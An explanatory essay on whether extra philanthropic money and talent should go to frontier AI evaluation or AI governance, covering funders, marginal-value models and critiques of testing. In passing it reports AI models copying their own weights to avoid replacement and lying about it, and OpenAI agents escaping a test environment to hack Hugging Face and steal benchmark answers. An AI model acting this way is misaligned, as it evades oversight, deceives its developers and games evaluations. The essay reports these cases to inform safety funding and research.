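# Frontier model evaluation or AI governance: where additional effort and money should go

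## The two kinds of work and who pays for them

People work on frontier model evaluation and AI governance to lower the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Evaluators test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to learn what they can do and how they behave. People in governance work on the laws, standards and public bodies that constrain AI developers, and on the political support that such rules need. People in both fields seek money from some of the same philanthropists. Anyone deciding which field to donate to or work in needs to know what each includes and who already pays for it.

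### Evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a Californian nonprofit, tested whether the model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The model did badly at these tasks. The Center's testing team later became METR, which is now one of the best-known third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models developed by others.

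How well a model does on a test depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out its best performance. In the GPT-4 test, the testers did not train the model further on the tasks, as OpenAI noted when it published the result. The model's failure was therefore weaker evidence of inability than a failure after weeks of extra training would have been.

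A misbehaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it could act badly, for example by deceiving someone or breaking a restriction. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a London evaluator, published experiments in which it gave models a goal and let them find documents about the developer's plan to replace them. Some models tried to copy a file labelled as their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto another server, and some gave false answers when the researchers asked about it. A capability score cannot replace this kind of test, because a model that is very good at hacking might never hack anyone without permission.

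### Governance

Governance research studies which rules, standards and institutions should apply to AI. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors, is a typical example. It proposes that governments set safety standards for frontier developers, require them to register and report, and create the means to enforce compliance.

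Advocacy is work to get rules adopted, including lobbying, briefing lawmakers, public campaigns and electoral spending. In 2024 the youth-led group Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

State capacity is the staff, money, expertise and legal powers that a government has to oversee AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. The specialists who would have to use these powers work in the Commission's AI Office, and their number and skill are as much a part of state capacity as the powers themselves.

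### Work on the boundary

One way to sort borderline cases is by what the work produces. Work that produces findings about particular models is evaluation, while work that produces rules, institutions, political support or means of enforcement is governance.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body whose staff test frontier models. Its testing counts as evaluation by this rule, but its staff are also part of state capacity, since a government that can test a model itself has less need to take the developer's word. How an analyst classifies the institute can determine which kind of work appears better funded. Suppose, with invented figures, that philanthropists give $50 million to outside testers and $50 million to policy groups, while a government spends $100 million on a testing institute. Evaluation then receives three times as much as governance if the institute counts as evaluation,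 and a third as much if it counts as governance.

People cross this boundary too. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, interviewed Alexander Berger, who runs the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Berger argued that philanthropists should build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly because regulators could later hire the same people. On that view, a grant to an evaluator also builds governments' future capacity to regulate, but only if regulators are created and can pay enough to recruit the evaluator's staff.

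Organizations that write auditing standards belong on the governance side. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, develops standards for how outside auditors should examine frontier developers but doesn't conduct the audits itself. Sorting grants by the word "evaluation" would misclassify the institute because the word is in its name.

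Among people who work on governance, those who build tools for verifying international agreements look least like policy people. They might build a device that lets inspectors confirm that a foreign data centre is not training a larger model than a treaty allows. This takes chip designers and cryptographers, so a funder that sorts work by skill will probably file it under technical research or security. Sorted by what it produces, the work is governance, because the device would check whether a state is complying with the treaty. A published total for "technical" work can therefore include governance money that is missing from the total for "policy".

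### Who does the work

The table sorts the main organisations by what they mostly do. Several do more than one thing.

| Work | Main organisations | Main payers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation inside developers | Teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | The companies themselves |
| Third-party evaluation outside government | METR, Apollo Research | Philanthropic funders; for some groups, AI companies as customers |
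| Government testing | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers |
| Governance research | Centre for the Governance of AI, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Institute for Law & AI, RAND | Philanthropic funders; governments for part of RAND's work |
| Advocacy | Encode, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI | Philanthropic funders and individual donors |
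| Regulation and enforcement | European AI Office | Taxpayers |

AI companies also do their own lobbying, often against the groups in the advocacy row. Besides the evaluators, several technical groups do some testing alongside other research. Redwood Research studies how developers could keep control of a model that might be working against them. FAR.AI does technical safety research and helps bring new people into the field. Epoch AI publishes benchmarks and data on AI progress.

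### Who pays

Companies pay for their in-house tests and sometimes bring in outsiders. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach, including Redwood. Philanthropy had built Redwood, which Smith reports received a $36 million grant in November 2025. Berger says such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", though his organisation made the grant, so he has an interest in saying so.

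Company money may also arrive through charitable vehicles. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, to which it would commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund could in principle pay for tests or governance research, but not for much advocacy, because the company ruled out using any of that equity for lobbying or political giving, in the US or abroad. Anthropic's example of what the fund might support was help for workers displaced by AI.

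Governments pay for their own institutes and regulators. Berger told Smith that the government institutes had found it hard to keep staff.

The largest philanthropic payer is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. In a letter on the organisation's year, Berger put its 2025 giving across all causes at over $1 billion. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Its AI funding is smaller but has grown faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September, the organisation committed $168 million to AI in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in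 2026, roughly six times the 2024 total. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

These figures are commitments, and some cover several years. Redwood's newest support, more than $70 million, runs over two years, and Epoch AI's $68 million renewal runs over three. The recipients' spending will therefore rise more slowly than the amounts committed.

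The totals also don't show how much Coefficient Giving spends on governance. It describes them as covering its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", where fieldbuilding means training and recruiting people. Besides Redwood and Epoch AI, its examples are $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million towards an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Those four awards come to about $308 million, and none is for lobbying, legal drafting or campaigns. But the funder does work on policy. It had recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and Luke Muehlhauser, who has long led its governance grantmaking, was one of the two people who recommended the Epoch AI renewal. The totals may therefore include some governance money, and they almost certainly leave some out. No one can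 use the $1 billion to work out the ratio of evaluation to governance spending, or to prove that governance has plenty of money or too little.

Other philanthropic funders are much smaller, though several are growing. They include Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Each moved at most tens of millions of dollars for AI safety in 2025. They often back the same groups as Coefficient Giving. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), all but Longview were among the principal supporters behind FAR.AI's 2025 commitments. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is a newer funder, and Berger counts AI resilience among its big areas.

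Individual donors matter most for work that foundations cannot fund. US tax law bars charities from supporting candidates and limits their lobbying, so electoral spending has to come from money that people and companies have not already put into a foundation or other charitable fund.

### The expected $40 billion a year

Much current planning relies on a forecast that AI wealth will soon enlarge American philanthropy. In Smith, Berger put the addition at "$40-ish billion dollars a year", which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. His figure came from a model by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) starts from the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, then worth about $220 billion, and a pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. According to Smith, Ransohoff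 estimates the new philanthropic assets at $370 billion. If the holders spend 10% of that a year, they will give $37 billion, shared among all causes from malaria to the arts.

The 10% figure is the weakest part. US law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets a year, which on $370 billion would be about $18.5 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites the historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis, who finds that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". One reason to expect faster giving this time is the donors' belief that AI will change the world within a few years, but no group of this size has yet given that quickly.

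The forecast also assumed that both companies would sell shares to the public, and so far only Anthropic has. It listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised $93.5 billion (Reuters, *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026). At that price the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion, according to Pollard. The shares fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November and closed that day at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). By 4 December they had recovered to $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026). Scaling Pollard's figure to those prices puts the pledge at about $102 billion at the low and $124 billion on 4 December.

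Little of this is cash that a charity can spend. Pollard reports that Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares, but that many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put off the company's listing to 2027 and considers the moment "ill-advised", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of that year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it has also cut the target valuation for its current fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Even the lower target would make a 26% stake worth about $325 billion, well above the figure in Ransohoff's essay, so the delay has affected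 the forecast's timing more than its size.

Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. This is truer of future grants than of present ones, since most of what Coefficient Giving has spent came from the Facebook fortune. But a fall in AI shares would reduce the funding prospects of both outside evaluators and advocates, and donors whose wealth is in AI stock may hesitate to fund a campaign for rules that would lower its price.

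No one knows how much of the new money will reach AI safety. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures promised a further $3.5 billion to programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends, $2 billion of it for malaria. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributes the decision partly to the expectation that more donors will soon give to global health. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how large his own organisation would become, because the Anthropic donors will each decide for themselves.

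## What the next dollar or researcher is worth

A donor deciding whether to give $1 million to evaluation or governance needs to know how much good that money would do in each field, which is its marginal value. A field's record so far shows the average, which is all the good it has done divided by all the money spent on it. People usually take the best opportunities first, so the marginal value tends to be lower than the average. For example, an evaluator that spent its first $5 million on a test every developer now uses might spend its next $5 million on a slightly more accurate version, which would do much less good. The same reasoning applies to a researcher deciding where to spend a year of work.

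### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists often compare marginal values with a framework that Coefficient Giving created and that 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, later made quantitative. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good done per extra dollar into three ratios:

good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

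Importance is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases a field's resources, so it is larger for smaller fields. When the three are multiplied, "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

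Suppose, with invented figures, that solving 1% of a problem does 1,000 units of good, and that a 1% increase in the field's resources solves another 0.05% of the problem. If the field has $20 million, a 1% increase costs $200,000 and does 50 units of good, or 250 units per $1 million. If the field had $200 million, a 1% increase would cost $2 million and do the same 50 units of good, or only 25 units per $1 million.

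The equation is true by definition because its units cancel, so its usefulness depends entirely on the three estimates. Tractability is usually the hardest to estimate because it requires a forecast. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, and adds up the scores. It treats a total difference of three points or fewer as a close call. A field with a tenth of another's funding therefore gains two points, too few to settle the choice on their own.

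The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries of each problem. A narrow problem picked for its promise tends to score better than a broad one, so a comparison of "tests for bioweapons skills" with "AI governance" would favour the tests from the start. Importance and neglectedness also need the same boundaries. If the estimate of importance includes the benefit of tests that companies run on their own models, the estimate of neglectedness needs to include what the companies spend on those tests.

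Neglect is a promising sign when others have ignored a problem for bad reasons, such as caring little about future generations. But if funders avoid a kind of lobbying because it doesn't work, its small budget is no reason to fund it.

### An example with logarithmic returns

The framework gives the marginal value at one level of funding, so an analyst has to assume how that value changes as funding grows. A common assumption is logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of a field's resources does the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

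The total value is k ln(x), where x is the money in the field, ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant for how productive the field is. The marginal value is the slope of that curve, k/x. The constant k combines importance and tractability, and 1/x is neglectedness.

Suppose evaluation has $200 million and governance has $20 million. These figures are invented, and actual spending is hard to establish. If x is in millions of dollars and k is 100 in both fields, the next $1 million is worth about 100/200 = 0.5 units in evaluation and about 100/20 = 5 units in governance. With these budgets, the next $1 million does more good in evaluation only if evaluation's k is more than ten times governance's.

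A donor who relied on the average return here would overestimate what the next $1 million would add. Counting from the first $1 million, evaluation has produced 100 × ln(200), or about 530 units. That is an average of 2.65 units per $1 million, about five times what the next $1 million would add.

The ranking also changes as funding grows. Suppose k is 300 for evaluation and 100 for governance. Governance is still the better place for the next $1 million, at 5 units against 1.5. But once governance funding reaches about $67 million, both fields offer 1.5 units per additional $1 million, and from then on evaluation should receive three dollars for every dollar that goes to governance. A small donor can ignore this change, but Coefficient Giving can't, because closing the $47 million gap would take less than a seventh of what it committed to AI in August 2026 alone.

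The example also helps clarify what people mean when they call a field crowded. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, by a funder who mostly makes grants of under $50,000, calls evaluations "massively overinvested". One reason it gives is that tests can warn of a misaligned superintelligence but cannot fix one. This is an argument that k is low, and it would be just as strong if evaluators had no money. Showing that a field has too much money also requires estimating x and comparing k/x with what the money could do elsewhere.

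### Where the logarithm comes from and where it fails

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4* of a series on research priorities, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different one-off problems, and suggested lobbying for a range of related policy changes as one example.

The argument assumes that problems vary enormously in difficulty, with about as many costing around $1 million to solve as around $10 million or $100 million. If the harder ones are no more valuable on average, and people solve the easy ones first, then each tenfold rise in spending does roughly the same amount of good. This roughly holds even when people cannot tell which problems are easy. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt modelled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with people working on all of them at once. If returns were exactly logarithmic, marginal value would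 halve as spending rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units. In the model, it fell by a factor of 1.4, or by 1.9 with 200 problems, which covered a wider range of difficulty.

Some real data fit the law of logarithmic returns. US regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially, and Cotton-Barratt points out that logarithmic returns would produce this result. The other examples are falling production costs and the effect of income on quality of life. None of the examples involves lobbying, so applying the law to governance rests on theory.

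The theory assumes that no single success matters far more than the rest, which may well be false in governance. A binding treaty could matter more than all the smaller policy wins combined, and money spent on it would achieve almost nothing until it passed. A donor who has no idea whether success would take $10 million or $1 billion can still treat expected value as logarithmic in spending, because each doubling has a similar chance of being the one that secures the treaty. If the donor has a good estimate of the cost, that estimate is a better guide.

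The formula k/x can greatly overstate the value of the first dollars in a very small field with start-up costs. If a campaign needs $5 million for lawyers, polling and staff in the capital before it can influence a bill, the first $2 million achieves nothing unless someone supplies the other $3 million. A nearly empty field may also have no experienced people to hire.

Returns can even rise for a while, for instance if each group that joins a coalition makes the next one easier to recruit. 80,000 Hours thinks this is likelier within single organisations than across whole problem areas. Young fields may lie somewhere in between. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. The first-rate group grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with its square root in new ones. For the same invented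 budgets of $200 million and $20 million, the choice of curve changes the answer a great deal:

| Returns | Total value | Marginal value | How many times larger the bigger field's constant must be to match the smaller field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | k ln(x) | k/x | 10 |
| Square root | c√x | c/(2√x) | about 3.2 |
| Constant | cx | c | 1 |
| Rising | cx² | 2cx | 0.1 |

AI evaluation and AI governance are both young fields, so the square root is at least as good a guess as the logarithm, and it lowers the threshold from ten to about three. The example also treats the fields as separate. If each is worth more when there is more of the other, money spent on one changes the constant for the other.

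Nobody has measured k for either field, though it can be estimated in principle. For example, if funding for medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy grows by six months a decade, then each 3% of extra funding adds about 0.6 months, assuming research causes the entire gain. Evaluation and governance have no agreed unit of output like a month of healthy life, so estimates of k for these fields are judgements.

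### Work that someone else would have paid for

An extra dollar from a donor often adds less than a dollar to the field, because a company, a government or another funder would have paid for the work anyway. Economists call this displacement, and the discussion so far has not accounted for it.

Suppose a donor pays $1 million for a set of hacking tests that a developer would otherwise have bought six months later. The gift produces the results six months earlier and frees $1 million of the developer's money, so its effect also depends on how the developer spends that money. If the developer buys more chips to train a stronger model, the gift may have done net harm. If it pays for a different safety test, the donor has in effect paid for that one. If a foundation would otherwise have bought the hacking tests, the money it saves goes to its next-best grant, which may be nearly as good.

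*Coefficient Giving's AI Safety and Security Need More Funders (2025)* estimated that the organisation could typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funder. Good Ventures chose not to fund some promising groups, including conservative ones that might do useful policy work. The donor's identity also matters in policy. Right-of-centre groups benefit from visibly right-of-centre money, and groups working on European rules from European money. Many grantees want less than half of their budget from any one source, so a dollar from elsewhere may let Good Ventures add about a dollar of its own.

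In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd guessed that groups outside the main funder's scope could reach only about a quarter of the available money, and that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in one round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both estimates are informal, and Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit donors when it published its own estimate. Its AI commitments have roughly tripled since. The multiple may have fallen for groups it can fund, but the increase hasn't directly helped groups it can't.

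### The equilibrium argument

In 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, extended the idea of displacement. The contributor proposed judging safety work by whether it changes the level of effort that companies and governments tend to return to.

The first half of the argument is that an AI company has a commercial reason to pay for safety, because harmful models damage its brand and invite lawsuits and regulation. The company will fund safety work until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable. If it wants $50 million of safety work and a charity provides $10 million of that for free, the company will spend $40 million. The total amount of safety work stays the same, and the company has $10 million more for its other plans.

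The other half concerns alarm, which the contributor compared to a thermostat. Visible warning signs alarm companies, officials and the public, who respond with more safety effort. That effort prevents further warning signs, and the alarm fades. Work that prevents a warning sign therefore also prevents some of the effort the sign would have prompted. The contributor thought such work could even be slightly harmful until models are capable enough to take over if unrestrained, because a large warning sign before then might lead to a treaty. The contributor recommended funding work outside this loop, mainly political advocacy and methods of verifying treaties, and also exempted ambitious alignment research that would help only with later models from the objection.

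The argument relies heavily on July's attack on Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment to steal the answers to a benchmark. The forum contributor said companies had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety after the attack. That is plausible, but the contributor gave no spending figures, and Platformer thought few people were ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

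People can also react only to what they notice. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, reports, based on OpenAI's own account, that the misbehaviour developed over months and that the company was unaware of some of the hacks for weeks. Evaluators who find and publish such behaviour add to the visible warning signs, so on the thermostat model their work should increase other people's safety effort. The contributor partly accepted this but worried that an early discovery could prevent a bigger and more persuasive incident.

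A charity's money becomes useless by displacing a company's own spending only if the company already pays for the same kind of work and the charity's version serves it equally well. A company that spends nothing on publishing unflattering findings about itself has nothing to cut when METR or Apollo Research publishes some. It also can't replace a tester whose value lies in being independent. Charitable money is most likely to displace company spending on work that makes a product more reliable or saves the company from embarrassment.

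Even if others cut back in response to a project, they may offset only part of its gain. If they cut effort worth 30% of what the project achieves, 70% remains. The contributor did not estimate this fraction and conceded that the response can be late and uneven. It can also be weak. In arguing for advocacy, the contributor suggested that the world might now be better prepared for pandemics if well-funded lobbyists had been at work before Covid-19. If so, Covid-19 did not prompt enough effort by itself, even though it was one of the largest warnings in living memory.

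This complicates the recommendation. If incidents reliably led to good rules, governments would write them without advocates, so money for advocacy would be displaced too. Companies might also respond by spending more on lobbying. The contributor answered that lobbying would at least cost companies money, that the public distrusts them, and that advocates with plans ready could turn alarm into good policy. These points are reasonable, but they depend on the assumption that alarm alone is not enough to produce good policy. The case for advocacy is therefore strongest when incidents don't reliably lead to good rules, and preventing incidents is also more worthwhile then.

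A donor can still use the commercial half of the argument by asking whether a company would soon do the proposed work for its own reasons. The case for letting incidents happen is much weaker, because it depends on both the damage staying small and governments responding well.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Money helps only once someone turns it into work. If a funder has $100 million to give but only enough staff to assess $60 million of grants, another $10 million changes nothing this year. Staff are then the binding constraint, the resource whose shortage limits results.

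In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser described Coefficient Giving in similar terms in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). He estimated that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually go unspent for another year. One cause was that his colleagues, instead of mainly answering applications, increasingly identify a gap, design an organisation to fill it and look for a founder, which takes far more staff time per dollar. His list of missing projects included verification technology for agreements and more specialised outside auditors, so the shortage of grantmakers holds back both governance and evaluation.

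*Grantmaking for AI safety*, an August 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, reports that other major funders also say they are limited by staff. The review is only partly independent support because, as it discloses, Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the review's author.

A hire adds less than the full $30 million. If colleagues would have given the money away a year later, the hire only gets it out a year sooner. If a year's delay would reduce the grants' value by a fifth (an invented figure), making them on time is worth as much as $6 million of new grants.

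The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that money could be so hard to spend. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations that he thought could each put an extra $10 million to good use: METR, Apollo Research, Palisade Research (which studies dangerous AI behaviour), MATS (which trains AI safety researchers) and Tarbell (which supports journalism about AI). He wrote that the fund's part-time assessors move millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of investigation. Julia Wise, another commenter, replied that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most within the past year, though perhaps not at the level Alexander had in mind.

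Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving rates highly might still have a gap:

| Why the gap persists | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| The group wants a wider range of funders | Money from other donors |
| More money would do good, but less than the funder's other options | Nothing, since the marginal value is below the funder's bar |
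| The group found new uses for money after a recent grant, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months | Grantmakers' time |
| The group is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion | Grantmakers' time |

A gap in a group's budget is weak evidence that another dollar would do much good there until the donor knows why the gap exists. An outside donor's money is most useful to a group that wants a wider range of funders. If a group falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, the donor should give only after concluding that Coefficient Giving has misjudged it. If a group is just waiting for funding, the donor may bring the work forward by some months.

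Other commenters questioned the need for more grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 50 grantmakers served a field of about 1,400 people, or 28 people each, and thought the average grantmaker could handle more. A Coefficient Giving employee answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work in the field if they had funding. Another commenter asked why funders didn't investigate less. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, replied in June that funders already demanded less rigour than a year earlier.

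The hiring round drew more than 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. This shows that many people wanted the job, but not how many could do it well, so it doesn't prove that the shortage was imaginary, as some commenters claimed. Muehlhauser said he kept a high bar partly because managers' time was also scarce, which suggests that hiring is limited by a shortage of managers as well as a shortage of qualified applicants.

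Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought the field had plenty of money but few strong applicants, and asked whether more grantmakers would help in that situation. The answer depends on whether funders can create good organisations by recruiting founders, and Scher had seen no evidence that justified confidence that they can. Muehlhauser reported strong success with this method but gave no figures. Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had commented earlier that a staff shortage had limited its technical grants, but that a search for missed opportunities had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

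What limits grantmaking can change quickly. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* says that grantmakers had lacked good projects for years and then, within a month or two, lacked money. It was written before the present growth in funding and relied mostly on word of mouth. Today a donor who can judge organisations personally contributes scarce judgement as well as money, whereas one who adds to a large funder's pool may contribute only money.

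### Who should do which work

A person's skills can matter more than either field's budget. 80,000 Hours says that top performers often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person in their field. Its scoring system gives up to four points for personal fit, equivalent to a factor of 100, and two points for a tenfold difference in funding. The 10 to 100 range is rough, but an outstanding evaluator who would make a mediocre lobbyist should probably stay in evaluation, even if governance is more underfunded. 80,000 Hours also warns that people underestimate how much their interests and skills can change, so current enthusiasm is an imperfect guide.

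When people coordinate, they should look at comparative advantage, which is how much better each person is at one job than another, relative to everyone else. Suppose a funder has one post in each field. Ana would do 10 units of good in evaluation or 8 in governance, and Ben would do 6 in evaluation or 2 in governance. Together they do 14 units of good if Ana takes the governance post and 12 if she takes the evaluation post, even though evaluation is her stronger field and she is better at it than Ben.

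*The case against “EA cause areas”* argues that people who think explicitly about impact have an advantage large enough to outweigh sizeable diminishing returns in crowded fields. Whether the advantage is that large depends on how crowded the field is. In the logarithmic example with equal constants, a researcher would need to be more than ten times as productive in the larger field to do more good there. With square-root returns, they would need to be a little over three times as productive.

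Donors have comparative advantages as well. Individual Americans can fund electoral work, and a European's donation to a policy group in Brussels raises fewer questions about foreign influence. Such donors don't use this advantage when they fund a laboratory that any large foundation could fund.

### Giving now or later

Some opportunities disappear if the money is late. Coefficient Giving once gave seed funding to two researchers who were leaving a major AI developer, and they used it to start an organisation. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that the grant probably wouldn't have happened if the response had been slower, because both researchers had other offers. Political deadlines are even stricter, since a grant that arrives in July cannot help a group influence a vote in June.

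Early funding can also pay to train the people later donors want to hire. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, whose initial cohort had five fellows. Cohorts now have around 100 fellows, and Coefficient Giving says that, by the programme's own count, 80% of MATS alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Some of them would have done so without MATS, so that percentage is higher than the programme's effect.

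Under logarithmic returns, a donation to a fast-growing field does less good the later it is made. If governance grows from $20 million to $100 million while k stays at 100, the value of its next $1 million falls from 5 units to 1. A donor who invests the money in the meantime does more good by waiting only if the investment grows faster than the field. Money that earns 10% while the field grows by 50% does about 73% of the good it could have done at the start. If Anthropic's shareholders bring billions of dollars into AI safety, other donors have a strong reason to give before that money arrives.

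But part of the early donor's advantage fades, because later donors would have paid for some of the same work. In the example, being $1 million ahead is worth about 5 units when the field has spent $20 million in total, and about 0.5 once it has spent $200 million. Much of the benefit comes from having the results earlier, which matters most if the decisions they could influence will be made soon.

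Productivity can also rise over time. Coefficient Giving admitted in 2025 that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work. Newer models had given researchers better tools, and AI progress had increased the political appetite for advocacy. A donor who had saved money for those years would have found better opportunities than before. Waiting makes sense when k is growing faster than x, or when the donor expects to learn enough to choose much better grants. It makes less sense for someone who expects AI to take over most research within a few years, since money spent after the most dangerous systems are in use may be too late to affect how companies build them.

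## Whether evaluations are worth much without rules that act on them

A test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result. A developer might add safeguards or hold the model back, or a government might force it to do so. If the developer does neither, spending another $1 million on testing adds knowledge but does little to reduce risk. The value of more testing therefore depends partly on governance, and some critics think that value is close to zero or even negative without binding rules.

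### How evaluators expect testing to reduce risk

Evaluators begin with a harm they fear and work back to something they can safely test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure in four steps:

1. The testers list the ways in which a model could cause serious harm, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon.
2. They design proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that a model should be able to do if it could cause the harm.
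3. They try to get the model to do those tasks.
4. If it can, someone takes action, for instance by delaying its release or pausing training until the developer has dealt with the risk.

Evaluators can do everything on this list except the final step, which needs the developer or a government with power over it.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) explains in detail how audits should reduce risk. The most direct way is to catch dangerous models before developers release them or connect them to the internet, and catching only some of them still helps. Tests could also speed up research on alignment, meaning how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, because researchers can discover safely that a method has failed and try again. Without tests, they may learn of the failure only when a released model causes an accident. A striking demonstration, such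 as one showing that a model has superhuman hacking skills, could also persuade officials to require safety measures.

Apollo assumed that regulations would require both independent outside audits and action when the results were worrying. It wrote that if these assumptions were wrong, it was "not clear that auditing will be a good marginal investment".

METR says it wants to publish evidence about what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, so that the world gets early warnings and can verify what developers are doing. It also prototyped a scheme in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models reach measured levels of capability, and many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. Such a policy can restrict a model based on test results without any law, but the company that wrote it can usually change it.

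The British government's testers claim even less power. In its published approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, called itself a "secondary check" and said it was neither a regulator nor responsible for developers' release decisions. It did not aim to declare any system safe because, as it later explained, the science is too young to support such a certificate. The institute's influence comes mainly through advice. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, its findings feed into daily contact with AI companies and national security officials, and help companies strengthen their safeguards.

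### The case against more testing

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, attacked this plan in a 2026 essay, *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*. The argument has four premises:

- Testing prevents catastrophes only if someone must restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous.
- No rule requires this, and no outside test has ever forced a company to do anything.
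- Testing draws money, talent and attention away from the effort to pass such rules.
- Testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Companies may carry on until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, when they should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone.

The adviser concluded that evaluation should get no more investment and that stopping it altogether might be right. The essay also disputes that evaluators are independent of the companies they test. It ends by recommending ControlAI as a better use of the money, so the adviser has a stake in the conclusion, though that doesn't make the premises false.

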